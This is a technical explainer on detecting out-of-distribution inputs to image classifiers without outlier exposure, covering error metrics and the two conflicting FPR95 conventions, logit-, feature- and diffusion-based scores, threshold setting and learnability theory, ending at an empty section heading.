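# Out-of-distribution detection without outlier exposure: error rates and hard cases

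## The detection problem and how its errors are counted

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs to a deployed classifier that lie outside the distribution of its training data. The classifier assigns every input to one of the fixed set of classes it learned, even if the input fits none of them. A detector either accepts the classifier's answer or flags the input, so that the system can abstain or pass the case to a person.

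In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) used a collection of 15,675 photographs of apple leaves to train an image network to sort leaves into five classes: scab, rust, powdery mildew, frog-eye leaf spot and healthy. The network's balanced accuracy (its accuracy averaged over the classes) was 93.4% on test photographs. Shah then gave it a photograph of a flower. The network had no class for anything other than apple leaves, and it put the flower in one of the five classes with near certainty. A working detector would have flagged the photograph as out-of-distribution.

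The network's design makes this kind of error easy. Its last hidden layer holds a vector of numbers, called features, that summarise the image. The network uses these features to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides the results by their sum, so the probabilities add up to one whatever the input. No setting of the five probabilities means "none of these", and because the exponential grows so fast, a modest lead for one logit becomes a large lead in probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits, when given random noise, had an average confidence of 91% in the digit it chose.

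Their paper gave the field its usual framing, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits it with coining the name. Hendrycks and Gimpel separated two questions about a trained classifier: whether it will get an example wrong, and whether the example comes from a different distribution than the training data. They argued that the classifier's confidence is misleading on its own but useful for comparison, since it tends to be lower on foreign inputs than on familiar ones. The digit classifier had 91% confidence on noise, yet it gave a random test digit higher confidence than a random noise image about 90% of the time. They also provided an easy way to run experiments, using one dataset's test images as the familiar inputs and another dataset's images as the foreign ones.

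### Which inputs count as out of distribution

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data and belongs to one of the same classes. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution, which can result from semantic shift or covariate shift. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a new class, as the flower does. In covariate shift, the class is familiar but the input looks different, as when a grower photographs an apple leaf with rust using another camera or out of focus.

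Researchers disagree about what a detector should do with the blurred leaf. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark covering nearly forty detection methods, holds that a blurry dog is still a dog and that the detector should accept it. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, defines in-distribution more narrowly. If the training set of cats and dogs lacks some breeds, it counts dogs of those breeds as out of distribution too. Flagging the same picture would therefore be an error under one definition and correct under the other. Most experiments test for new classes, so "OOD" without qualification means an input that belongs to none of the training classes.

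Zhang and colleagues also formally define one distribution as OOD relative to another if almost all of its probability lies where the other has almost none. The condition covers inputs and labels together, so a picture of a car labeled "car" has zero density under a dataset of animals. But a detector receives only the picture and has to determine from it that the correct label is not one of the dataset's classes, which is hard when the picture closely resembles one of those classes.

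Researchers also distinguish near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training classes, from far-OOD inputs, which plainly differ from them. Shah treated flowers as near-OOD and cars as far-OOD, expecting cars to be easier to reject, but for most methods in the study they were not. How similar images look to a person can differ from how similar their features are in a network. Benchmarks also use different criteria to sort datasets into the two groups. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues grouped the other datasets by what the pictures show. For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they found that approach too ambiguous and grouped datasets by how well detectors did on them. A finding that near-OOD inputs are harder to detect is therefore informative for CIFAR-10, but for ImageNet it partly follows from how the datasets were grouped.

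### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Nearly every detector works by computing a single number for each input and comparing it with a cut-off. Write S(x) for the score of an input x, with higher values for inputs that look more in-distribution, and λ for the threshold. The detector accepts x if S(x) ≥ λ and flags it otherwise. Hendrycks and Gimpel's score was simply the largest softmax probability. (Some authors let the score run the other way, so that high values mean OOD. This changes the sign and nothing else.)

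Such a detector can go wrong in two ways:

- A miss is an OOD input that the detector accepts. The miss rate is the probability that S(x) ≥ λ when x is OOD.
- A false alarm is an ID input that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the probability that S(x) < λ when x is ID.

Raising λ flags more inputs, both familiar and OOD, so misses fall and false alarms rise. A designer can set the false-alarm rate to 5% without any OOD examples by scoring a held-out set of familiar inputs and choosing λ so that 5% of them score below it. Measuring the miss rate requires OOD inputs, and the result holds only for OOD inputs of the same kind.

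Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold and report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold λ varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID input gets a higher score than a random OOD input, so 100% is a perfect ranking and 50% is chance. For the softmax score on flowers, Shah's table of results gives an AUROC of 41.5%, while the discussion gives 58%. Reversing the direction of the score would turn 41.5% into 58.5%, which may explain the discrepancy. Both figures are close to chance, so the classifier's confidence barely distinguished leaves from flowers.

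### The two meanings of FPR95

The other standard measure is FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Its meaning depends on which class is treated as positive, and some papers choose in-distribution inputs while others choose out-of-distribution inputs.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treated ID as the positive class. Their FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID images. If the detector's task is to flag OOD images, this is the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate. Most papers on images follow this convention, including the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), and Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. The vocabulary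 can still mislead. The 2024 survey links FPR95 to a model's "propensity for false alarms", although accepting an OOD input is a missed detection.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treated OOD inputs as the positive class. Their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. They chose this metric because catching nearly all anomalies with few false alarms is useful in practice.

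Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, noticed that papers cite one another while switching between the two calculations without saying so. They proposed adding the subscript ID or OOD to FPR95, but later papers have mostly kept the name without a subscript. The convention has changed even within one benchmark, since *OpenOOD* (2022) took ID as positive and its successor takes OOD as positive. An earlier version of the successor paper, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), defined the measure as the false positive rate at a 95% true *negative* rate, which, read literally, is always 5%. Software libraries differ too. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* codes OOD inputs as positive, whereas the evaluation code in the detectors library codes ID inputs as positive. Shah does not name the positive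 class, so the reported FPR95 of 1.000 for the softmax score on flowers could mean that the detector accepted practically every flower, or that catching 95% of the flowers would have meant flagging practically every leaf.

From here on, FPR95 means the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Results that use the opposite calculation are labeled "reverse FPR95".

Two hypothetical detectors show how extreme the difference can be. Detector A scores 90% of OOD inputs below every ID input and the other 10% above every ID input. Detector B gives all OOD inputs the same score, which is higher than the scores of exactly 10% of ID inputs.

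| | AUROC | FPR95 | Reverse FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Detector B | 90% | 100% | 10% |

At 5% false alarms, detector A misses only the 10% of OOD inputs that it ranks above all other inputs, while detector B misses every OOD input. To catch 95% of OOD inputs, however, detector A has to flag every ID input, while detector B has to flag only 10% of them. No formula converts one FPR95 into the other, so a table that mixes the two conventions doesn't give a valid comparison.

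AUROC does not depend on which class is positive, as Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out, since swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves the ranking unchanged. But its value of 90% for both detectors does not show how either performs at a fixed threshold. It averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, such as one that flags half of all legitimate inputs. Real results show the same problem in a milder form. Liang and colleagues tested the softmax score of a CIFAR-10 classifier on images cropped from Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The AUROC was 95.3%, yet the detector accepted 34.7% of the Tiny ImageNet images at the 95% threshold.

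### Rare outliers and the worth of an alarm

Both error rates are conditional, one as a share of the OOD inputs and the other as a share of the ID inputs. A person who receives the alarms also needs to know what fraction of them are correct, and that depends on how common OOD inputs are.

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 (1%) are OOD. The threshold flags 5% of ID inputs, and we assume the detector misses 48% of OOD inputs. It then catches 52 OOD inputs and raises 495 false alarms on the 9,900 ID inputs, so 52 of its 547 alarms, or 9.5%, are correct. Even if a better score let the detector catch all 100 OOD inputs, the 495 false alarms would remain, and under 17% of its alarms would be correct.

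In general, if π is the share of OOD inputs, m the miss rate and a the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)a].

When π is small, the second term in the denominator dominates. For half of the alarms in the example to be correct, a detector with no misses would need a false-alarm rate of about 1%, and the detector that misses 48% would need a rate of about 0.5%. Both are far below the 5% at which papers usually report results.

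Of the 9,453 inputs the detector accepts, 48 are OOD, about 0.5%, compared with 1% without a detector. Whether halving that share justifies 495 needless interruptions depends partly on how much work each one creates. Checking a leaf photograph again takes little effort, but reviewing every flagged scan in a hospital may take a lot.

Hendrycks and Gimpel recognised that AUROC is a poor guide when one class is much rarer than the other. They therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which depends on the proportions of the two classes in the test set. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich tested with one OOD example for every five ID examples. At that ratio, the detector with the 48% miss rate would be right in about 68% of its alarms. In a system where outliers make up one input in a hundred, the same detector at the same threshold would be right in 9.5% of its alarms.

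### What "without outlier exposure" excludes

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains the classifier to be uncertain on an auxiliary set of real outliers that must not overlap with the test outliers. Strictly speaking, a detector is free of outlier exposure only if its designers used no OOD examples to train the classifier, fit the score or choose the settings.

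Many detectors that leave the classifier untouched fail the last of these conditions. Liang and colleagues' own method, ODIN, requires no retraining, but they chose its two adjustable settings to give the lowest FPR95 on a separate set of 8,925 natural scenes. Zhang and colleagues criticise the worse practice of tuning a method on the same OOD data used to test it. Their benchmark tunes methods on OOD validation images whose classes do not appear in the test, but this still requires OOD examples.

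The effect of such tuning varies. When Liang and colleagues repeated it with different tuning sets, ODIN's FPR95 on the cropped Tiny ImageNet images was 4.3% for most sets, including random noise, and 6.6% for the least suitable. On a resized version of the same dataset, the least suitable set raised FPR95 from 7.5% to 14.9%.

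## How detectors compute a score from in-distribution data alone

For each input x, a trained classifier computes a feature vector z and a logit for each class. The logit of class c is ℓ_c = w_c · z + b_c, where the weight vector w_c and the constant b_c are learned in training. Post-hoc detectors compute the score S(x) from the logits, the features or both, without changing the classifier. Some also need statistics from the training images, such as the average feature vector of each class. Detectors that use density or diffusion models need a separate model of the images. None of these methods is fitted to real OOD inputs, so each relies on an assumption about how those inputs differ from in-distribution ones.

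### Scores from the logits

The maximum softmax probability that Hendrycks and Gimpel used as their baseline is

S_MSP(x) = max_c exp(ℓ_c) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j).

It requires no fitting beyond the classifier itself, and it assumes that OOD inputs leave the classifier less certain which class to choose. The maximum logit, S_max(x) = max_c ℓ_c, omits the softmax. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score, which combines all the logits:

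S_energy(x) = log Σ_c exp(ℓ_c).

The maximum logit and the energy score both rely on the assumption that OOD inputs produce smaller logits than in-distribution inputs do. The energy score is the log-sum-exp of the logits, and the energy is the negative of that score, so OOD inputs should have a low score and high energy.

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of them has no effect on it. Two inputs to a three-class classifier show what this loses:

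| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2, 2) | 99.5% | 8 | 8.005 |
| (6, 0, 0) | 99.5% | 6 | 6.005 |

In both rows the largest logit is 6 more than each of the others, so its softmax probability is e⁶/(e⁶ + 2). No threshold on that probability can separate the two inputs. A threshold of 7 on either of the other scores accepts the first input and flags the second.

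Liu and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 classifier that had a confidence of 1.0 on one of its own test images and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. They also showed that log S_MSP = S_max − S_energy. Both terms on the right tend to be larger for ID inputs, so the subtraction removes much of the difference between ID and OOD inputs that a detector could use.

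Researchers observe higher energy scores for in-distribution (ID) inputs in trained networks, but the standard cross-entropy loss does not guarantee them. The energy score depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax probabilities do not capture. The loss does not directly determine this level, because it stays the same if every logit of an input rises by the same amount. One explanation for the larger logits of ID inputs is that training raises the logit of the correct class, but the loss also pushes the other logits down.

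Other scores use the logits of the classes that the classifier did not choose. *Mining the Shadows* (2026) analyses a simplified model of the data in which OOD inputs, on average, reverse the usual ranking of these classes. *Mining the Shadows* also finds that noise can drown out this signal. Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, estimate how far the features would have to move for the classifier to choose class c instead of its prediction ŷ:

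D_c = |ℓ_ŷ − ℓ_c| / ‖w_ŷ − w_c‖.

The score is the average of D_c over the other classes, divided by the distance of z from the mean training feature. It is based on the assumption that ID features lie further from the decision boundaries than OOD features at the same distance from the mean. The two inputs in the table have the same logit differences, so their scores can differ only if their distances from the mean differ.

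### Distances between features

Feature scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. The best known uses the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues introduced to OOD detection in 2018. The detector computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that describes how features spread around their class means. The score is

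S(x) = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The inverse covariance makes the distance relative to the spread in each direction. Suppose one class has two uncorrelated features and is centred at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 1 vertically.

| Point | Euclidean distance from the centre | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| A = (3, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| B = (0, 2) | 2 | 4 |

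A is further from the centre than B in Euclidean distance, but it is only one standard deviation away, while B is two. The Mahalanobis score therefore ranks B as further out of distribution.

This ranking helps only if a vertical deviation indicates an unfamiliar class. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, tested a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 images as OOD inputs. The OOD images differed from ID images along the 120 directions in which the features varied most. They were similar to ID images along the remaining directions, but those directions still contributed much of the total distance and obscured the difference.

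Ren and colleagues' relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background term. The detector fits one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring their classes, and scores an input by

S(x) = −min_c [MD_c(z) − MD_0(z)],

where MD_c is the squared distance to class c and MD_0 the squared distance under the background Gaussian. In the two-dimensional example, add a second class of the same size and shape, centred at (12, 0). The background Gaussian then has its centre at (6, 0), a horizontal variance of 45 and a vertical variance of 1. The relative distance of A is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and that of B is 4 − 4.8 = −0.8, so A is now the more foreign point. But the centre of the first class also has a relative distance of −0.8, and so does the point (0, 100), because the vertical terms cancel. The relative distance thus assumes that OOD inputs differ from familiar ones along the directions that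 separate the training classes.

With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution data, switching from the ordinary distance to the relative one raised AUROC from 75% to 81%. The relative distance lost this advantage on a vision transformer that Ren and colleagues had pretrained on a large dataset and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, where it reached 93.1% and the ordinary distance reached 94.4%.

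### Mahalanobis++ and the length of the feature vector

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traced a different weakness to the Gaussian model, which assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, nearly all vectors have about the same length, but in several strong ImageNet classifiers, the lengths of the feature vectors varied widely, both between classes and within them.

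Variation in the length of feature vectors distorted the score. In the SwinV2 transformer, inputs with longer vectors had larger Mahalanobis distances, whether or not they were ID, so the detector accepted many OOD images with short vectors. Single-colour images, including plain black ones, tend to produce small activations, which explains why Mahalanobis detectors often missed them in the tests of *In or Out?* (2023).

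Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length, z / ‖z‖, before computing the means, the covariance and the score. Müller and Hein tested it on 44 ImageNet classifiers with five OOD datasets:

- The average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Normalising the relative distance had a smaller effect, from 41.8% to 38.9%.
- Mahalanobis++ improved on the ordinary distance for 41 of the 44 classifiers and was the best of all the methods tested for 30.
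- For a SwinV2 classifier on NINCO, an OOD dataset that its makers cleared of ImageNet classes, FPR95 fell from 58.2% to 31.3%.
- The same classifier had failed 10 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images, where failing meant an FPR95 of at least 10%. After normalisation it failed none.

Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with both augmentation and regularisation. Their feature lengths already behaved much as the Gaussian model predicts, and normalisation made detection slightly worse, raising FPR95 from 25.7% to 28.3% in one case. This supports the view that feature lengths that depart from the Gaussian model harm detection, since normalisation helped the classifiers that had them. Even with Mahalanobis++, however, the best classifier still accepted 17.7% of OOD images. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on the same distances by using their variance across classes.

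### Nearest neighbours

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, removed the Gaussian assumption altogether, after a statistical test had rejected normality for the features of each class. Their detector stores the normalised feature vector of every training image. For a new input it finds the k-th closest stored vector, u_k, and computes

S(x) = −‖z/‖z‖ − u_k‖.

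Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. The score makes no assumption about the shape of each class, but it does assume that OOD features fall where training features are sparse. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that having unusual features is not the same as being OOD. A classifier learns the features that separate its training classes, and an image from a new class may have those same features.

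### Activation shaping

Activation shaping alters the feature vector before the last layer turns it into logits. The detector then usually computes the energy score from the new logits.

*ReAct* (2021) introduced a method that caps every entry of z at a ceiling c, giving z′ = min(z, c), where c is a percentile of the activations on ID data, such as the 90th. The method assumes that OOD inputs produce a few extremely high activations, which inflate the logits. Suppose a class has a weight of 1 on each of four features, an ID input has features (2, 2, 2, 2) and an OOD input has (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 6.5). Both inputs have a logit of 8. With a ceiling of 2.5, the ID input's logit stays at 8 and the OOD input's logit falls to 4.

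ASH, from *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), sets most of an input's activations to zero, usually the smallest ones, and lightly adjusts the rest. SCALE (2024) multiplies the features by exp(r), where r is the sum of all the input's activations divided by the sum of its largest ones. Both methods use the input's own activations rather than statistics from the training set, but someone has to choose the percentile that separates large activations from small ones. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes two related methods. DICE keeps only the connections that contribute most to the output, and RankFeat removes the dominant component of the features.

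How well these rules work depends on the kind of network. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) shows that OOD inputs cause isolated spikes in a convolutional network, where most activations are zero or small. But in a vision transformer, activations spread evenly around zero and look alike for ID and OOD inputs. ASH had an AUROC of 83.7% on a convolutional ImageNet classifier and 36.8% on the transformer, which is worse than chance.

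### Hybrid scores

Hybrid methods combine the logits with feature information that the logits capture poorly. *ViM* (2022) assumes that ID features lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the full feature space, while OOD features also extend outside it. To find this subspace, the detector shifts the origin so that the logits need no constant term, then takes the directions in which the training features vary most. For a new input, it measures the length r(x) of the part of the feature vector outside the subspace.

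ViM then treats this length as the logit of an extra class, ℓ_0 = α r(x). The constant α is the average maximum logit on ID data divided by the average of r(x), which, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) explains, puts the extra logit on the same scale as the real ones. The score is the softmax probability of the extra class:

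exp(ℓ_0) / [exp(ℓ_0) + Σ_c exp(ℓ_c)].

High values of this probability indicate an OOD input. The probability rises with ℓ_0 − S_energy(x), so ViM ranks inputs exactly as an energy score with a penalty for features outside the subspace would.

Yang and colleagues' method, CORE, divides the feature vector differently. It takes the weight vector w_ŷ of the predicted class and splits z into a part parallel to it and a residual at right angles to it:

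z_∥ = (z · w_ŷ / ‖w_ŷ‖²) w_ŷ,  z_⊥ = z − z_∥.

Only the parallel part affects the logit of the predicted class. Yang and colleagues found that the residuals of ID images in the same class tend to point in a similar direction, whereas those of OOD images do so less. CORE therefore computes the average residual direction m_c of each class from ID images and compares a new input's residual with the direction of its predicted class:

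S_mem(x) = cos(z_⊥, m_ŷ).

Suppose w_ŷ = (1, 0) and m_ŷ = (0, 1), and two inputs have features (5, 3) and (5, −3). Both inputs have the same logit for the predicted class and residuals of the same length, but the cosines between their residuals and m_ŷ are 1 and −1. CORE standardises this cosine and the energy score, using their means and standard deviations on ID data, and adds them.

The residual and energy scores are less independent than Yang and colleagues suggest. Their paper describes the residual as what the classifier discards, and argues that the two scores should fail almost independently because they come from orthogonal parts of the features. But the residual is orthogonal only to the weights of the predicted class, so it still affects the other logits and, through them, the energy score. Orthogonal vectors also need not give statistically independent scores. In the two cases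 that Yang and colleagues plotted, the correlations between the scores were 0.30 and 0.40, which is low enough for the combination to be useful.

CORE was compared with 16 other scores on five classifiers, two trained on CIFAR-100 and three on ImageNet, with eight OOD datasets each. It had the highest average AUROC, 84.9%, ahead of Mahalanobis++ at 83.6%. The energy score alone reached 80.6% and the residual score alone 81.3%, so each contributed information the other lacked. CORE's average FPR95 was 59.2%, slightly worse than the 58.7% of ComboOOD, a method that adds Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores. CORE led on all three ImageNet classifiers, but ComboOOD was better on both CIFAR-100 classifiers. With CIFAR-10 images as the OOD data for a CIFAR-100 classifier, CORE's AUROC was 77.4%, below the 79.2% of the energy score alone. The residuals of such similar images can point in the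 same direction as those of ID images.

In the main ImageNet comparison, each method that needs ID data had only about 13 training images per class. This suits CORE, which estimates only one direction per class. With the full training set, CORE's AUROC improved by at most 0.8 percentage points, while the AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance on the vision transformer rose from 44.8% to 77.8%. The poor result for nearest-neighbour distance in the main comparison was therefore largely due to having too few stored images. With the full data for all methods, CORE still led the other methods tested on average across the three ImageNet classifiers.

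### Density and diffusion models

A classifier's features keep mainly what helps to tell the training classes apart, whereas a generative model learns what the training images look like and doesn't need class labels. The obvious score is the log-likelihood, S(x) = log p(x), where p is the probability density the model has learned. This score relies on OOD images having lower likelihood than ID images, but deep generative models often give them higher likelihood.

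Diffusion models allow another score. Such a model learns to recover a clean image from a noisy one, and a detector can measure how well it does so:

s(x) = E‖D(αx + βε, t) − x‖².

Here ε is random noise, α and β set the amounts of image and noise in the mixture at noise level t, and D is the model's reconstruction. E is the average over noise and noise levels. A high value should indicate an OOD image, because the model was trained only on ID images.

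Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show why OOD inputs can have lower reconstruction error than ID inputs. In a one-dimensional version of their example, the ID data lie at −1 and +1 and the OOD data at 0. Under heavy noise, an input could have come from either ID value, so the model's best estimate is close to their average, 0. It then reconstructs the OOD input almost perfectly and makes an error of about 1 on every ID input. They also prove that the average OOD error minus the average ID error is the sum of two terms. The first measures the mismatch between the distributions and is never negative, while the second measures how much harder the OOD images are to denoise. If the OOD images are much easier to denoise, the second term is negative and can outweigh the first.

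Their detector also measures sensitivity. It changes the noisy input slightly in 32 random directions, records how an intermediate layer of the diffusion model responds, and sums the variance along the three directions of strongest response. In the one-dimensional example, the reconstruction changes fastest near 0, where the two ID values are equally plausible, so sensitivity identifies the OOD input even though the reconstruction error does not. The detector standardises both measures on ID images and takes a weighted average. It chooses the layer using rotated and flipped ID images as stand-ins for OOD ones.

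Across 12 pairs of small-image datasets, DUO's AUROC averaged 89.7%, while the best earlier method in the comparison averaged 83.8%. With CIFAR-100 as ID and celebrity faces as OOD, DUO's AUROC was only 54.4%. DUO also needs a diffusion model trained on the ID images and 197 network evaluations per input, while most classifier-based scores need a single pass.

### Training that changes the features

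A designer who can retrain the classifier can shape its features without outliers. Supervised contrastive training pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. Prototype methods such as CIDER pull features toward a representative vector for their class and push the vectors of different classes apart. Tighter classes leave more empty space where OOD features would be easier to detect, but OOD features may not fall there.

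Sun and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour scoring on CIFAR-10 and reported an FPR95 of 29.2% after ordinary training and 11.1% after contrastive training. The contrastive loss may not account for the whole difference, since they trained the contrastive network for 500 epochs and the ordinary one for 100.

Augmentation, which trains the classifier on altered copies of its images, can help too. Zhang and colleagues tested AugMix, which blends several random distortions of an image. On near-OOD images for ImageNet, it raised the AUROC of maximum softmax probability from 76.0% to 77.5% and that of ASH from 78.2% to 82.2%. Other methods create artificial outliers during training, which brings them closer to outlier exposure.

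### Setting the threshold

Whatever the score, the threshold λ is set using ID images held out from the classifier's training. With 1,000 of these images and a target of 5% false alarms, λ goes between the 50th and 51st lowest scores. Training images would make the threshold too strict and cause more than 5% false alarms on new images. This is because networks tend to be more confident on images they were trained on, and a nearest-neighbour search can match a stored training image with itself at a distance of zero.

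The number of held-out images also affects how close the false-alarm rate comes to its target. With 1,000 images and a 5% target, the true rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. With a 0.5% target, which a system may need when outliers are rare, only five images fall below the threshold, and the standard error is about 0.22 points, nearly half the target. Reducing it to a tenth of the target would take about 20,000 images. Published FPR95 figures avoid this uncertainty because researchers usually set the threshold on the same ID test images they use for evaluation, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%.

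The held-out images must also resemble those the system will receive in use. *TriScore* (2026), a detector that combines energy with two other measures, states this assumption explicitly. A new camera can change the scores of familiar classes, and therefore the false-alarm rate. Errors in the held-out set can also change this rate. Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that research on OOD detection treats ImageNet's validation labels as correct, although they are often wrong. If 20 of 1,000 held-out images show none of the classes and have the lowest scores, a threshold that flags 50 images flags only 30 of the 980 in-distribution images. The false-alarm rate is then about 3% instead of the intended 5%, and the detector misses more OOD inputs.

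False alarms can be spread unevenly across classes even when the overall rate is correct. When Müller and Hein set the threshold to flag 5% of ID images for the SwinV2 classifier, the false alarms of the ordinary Mahalanobis score came from 634 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. With Mahalanobis++, they came from 728.

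## What theory says can be learned without outliers

Every score described so far rests on an assumption about OOD inputs, and no refinement of the score can remove the need for one. The best possible detector depends on the probability densities of both ID inputs, p(x), and OOD inputs, q(x). A designer who knew both exactly would flag an input when the ratio q(x)/p(x) exceeds a cut-off. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other detector with the same false-alarm rate misses fewer OOD inputs, because flagging inputs near a point x adds false alarms in proportion to p(x) and catches OOD inputs in proportion to q(x). *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that ranking inputs by this ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC.

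ID training data provide an estimate of p but no information about q. A detector built from them alone ranks inputs in a way that is optimal for some q and poor for others. Choosing a score therefore means assuming something about q, even if the designer doesn't state it.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that each input is a single number, that ID inputs follow a standard normal distribution, N(0, 1), and that the designer allows 5% false alarms. If OOD inputs follow N(2, 1), the ratio q(x)/p(x) is exp(2x − 2), which rises with x. The best detector therefore flags every input above 1.645, the value that 5% of ID inputs exceed. It misses the 36% of OOD inputs below this threshold. The ratio rises with x for any positive OOD mean, so the designer can find the threshold without knowing the mean, provided it is positive.

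A designer who does not know the direction of the shift can flag inputs more than 1.96 from zero on either side. The false alarm rate is then 2.5% on each side, and the detector misses 48% of OOD inputs.

| Detector | Miss rate if OOD inputs follow N(2, 1) | Miss rate if OOD inputs follow N(−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flags x > 1.645 | 36% | 99.99% |
| Flags x < −1.96 or x > 1.96 | 48% | 48% |

Knowing which side OOD inputs fall on lowers the miss rate by 12 percentage points, but being wrong raises it by 52. If OOD inputs come equally often from both sides, the right-sided detector misses 68% of them and has an AUROC of 50%, compared with 85.5% for the two-sided detector.

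Knowing the direction of the shift helps more when there are many features. Suppose an input has 100 independent features, each following N(0, 1) for ID inputs, and OOD inputs differ only by a shift of 2 in one feature. A designer who knows which feature shifts, and which way, can ignore the other 99 and miss only 36% of OOD inputs. A designer who knows neither can flag inputs that lie unusually far from the centre, as the Mahalanobis score does, but random variation in the other 99 features then obscures the shift, and the detector misses about 91%. Knowing the direction for one kind of outlier does not solve this problem for other kinds. Li and colleagues found that the feature directions that best reveal one OOD dataset can make another harder to detect.

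### Why the density of ID inputs is not enough

The two-sided detector flags the inputs with the lowest density p(x), which assumes something about the OOD density q. If q is constant over the range of possible inputs, the ratio q/p is highest where p is lowest, so flagging low-density inputs is the right choice. The detector fails if OOD inputs fall where ID inputs are common. For example, if OOD inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, they lie close to zero, where p is highest, and the two-sided detector misses practically all of them. A detector that flags inputs within 0.063 of zero also has a 5% false alarm rate, but catches practically all of them.

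Density also depends on the scale of measurement. Replacing each input x with y, the share of ID inputs smaller than x, loses no information. But it spreads the ID values evenly between 0 and 1, so their density is constant and cannot rank one input above another. Similarly, recording pixel brightness on a logarithmic scale would change which images have low density without changing the images. The ratio q/p stays the same in both cases, because the change of scale multiplies both densities at a given input by the same factor.

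Even a perfect density model would therefore not settle the question. Real models also make estimation errors, and they often give OOD images higher likelihood than ID images. Fang and colleagues cite a 2021 argument by Lily Zhang and co-authors that very small errors can make detection fail even if ID and OOD inputs never overlap.

### What "learnable" means

The Gaussian example assumes that the designer knows p exactly. Fang and colleagues ask what a learner can achieve from a finite sample, using the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. They call a mixture of an ID and an OOD distribution a domain, and the set of domains that the learner might face a domain space. The learner receives n labeled ID examples and chooses a rule h from a fixed set H, the hypothesis space. The rule either assigns an input to a training class or flags it. If a share π of test inputs are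 OOD, the rule's risk is

R(h) = (1 − π) R_in(h) + π R_out(h),

where R_in and R_out are its average losses on ID and OOD inputs. With a single training class and a loss of 1 for every error, these are the false-alarm rate and the miss rate.

OOD detection is learnable in a domain space if some algorithm satisfies

E[R(h_n)] − R* ≤ ε(n)

for every domain in the space. Here h_n is the rule that the algorithm chooses from n examples, R* is the lowest risk that rules in H can approach, and ε(n) is a bound that falls to zero as n grows. The definition allows errors, as long as the learner comes close to the best rule in H.

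### Overlap and the unknown share of outliers

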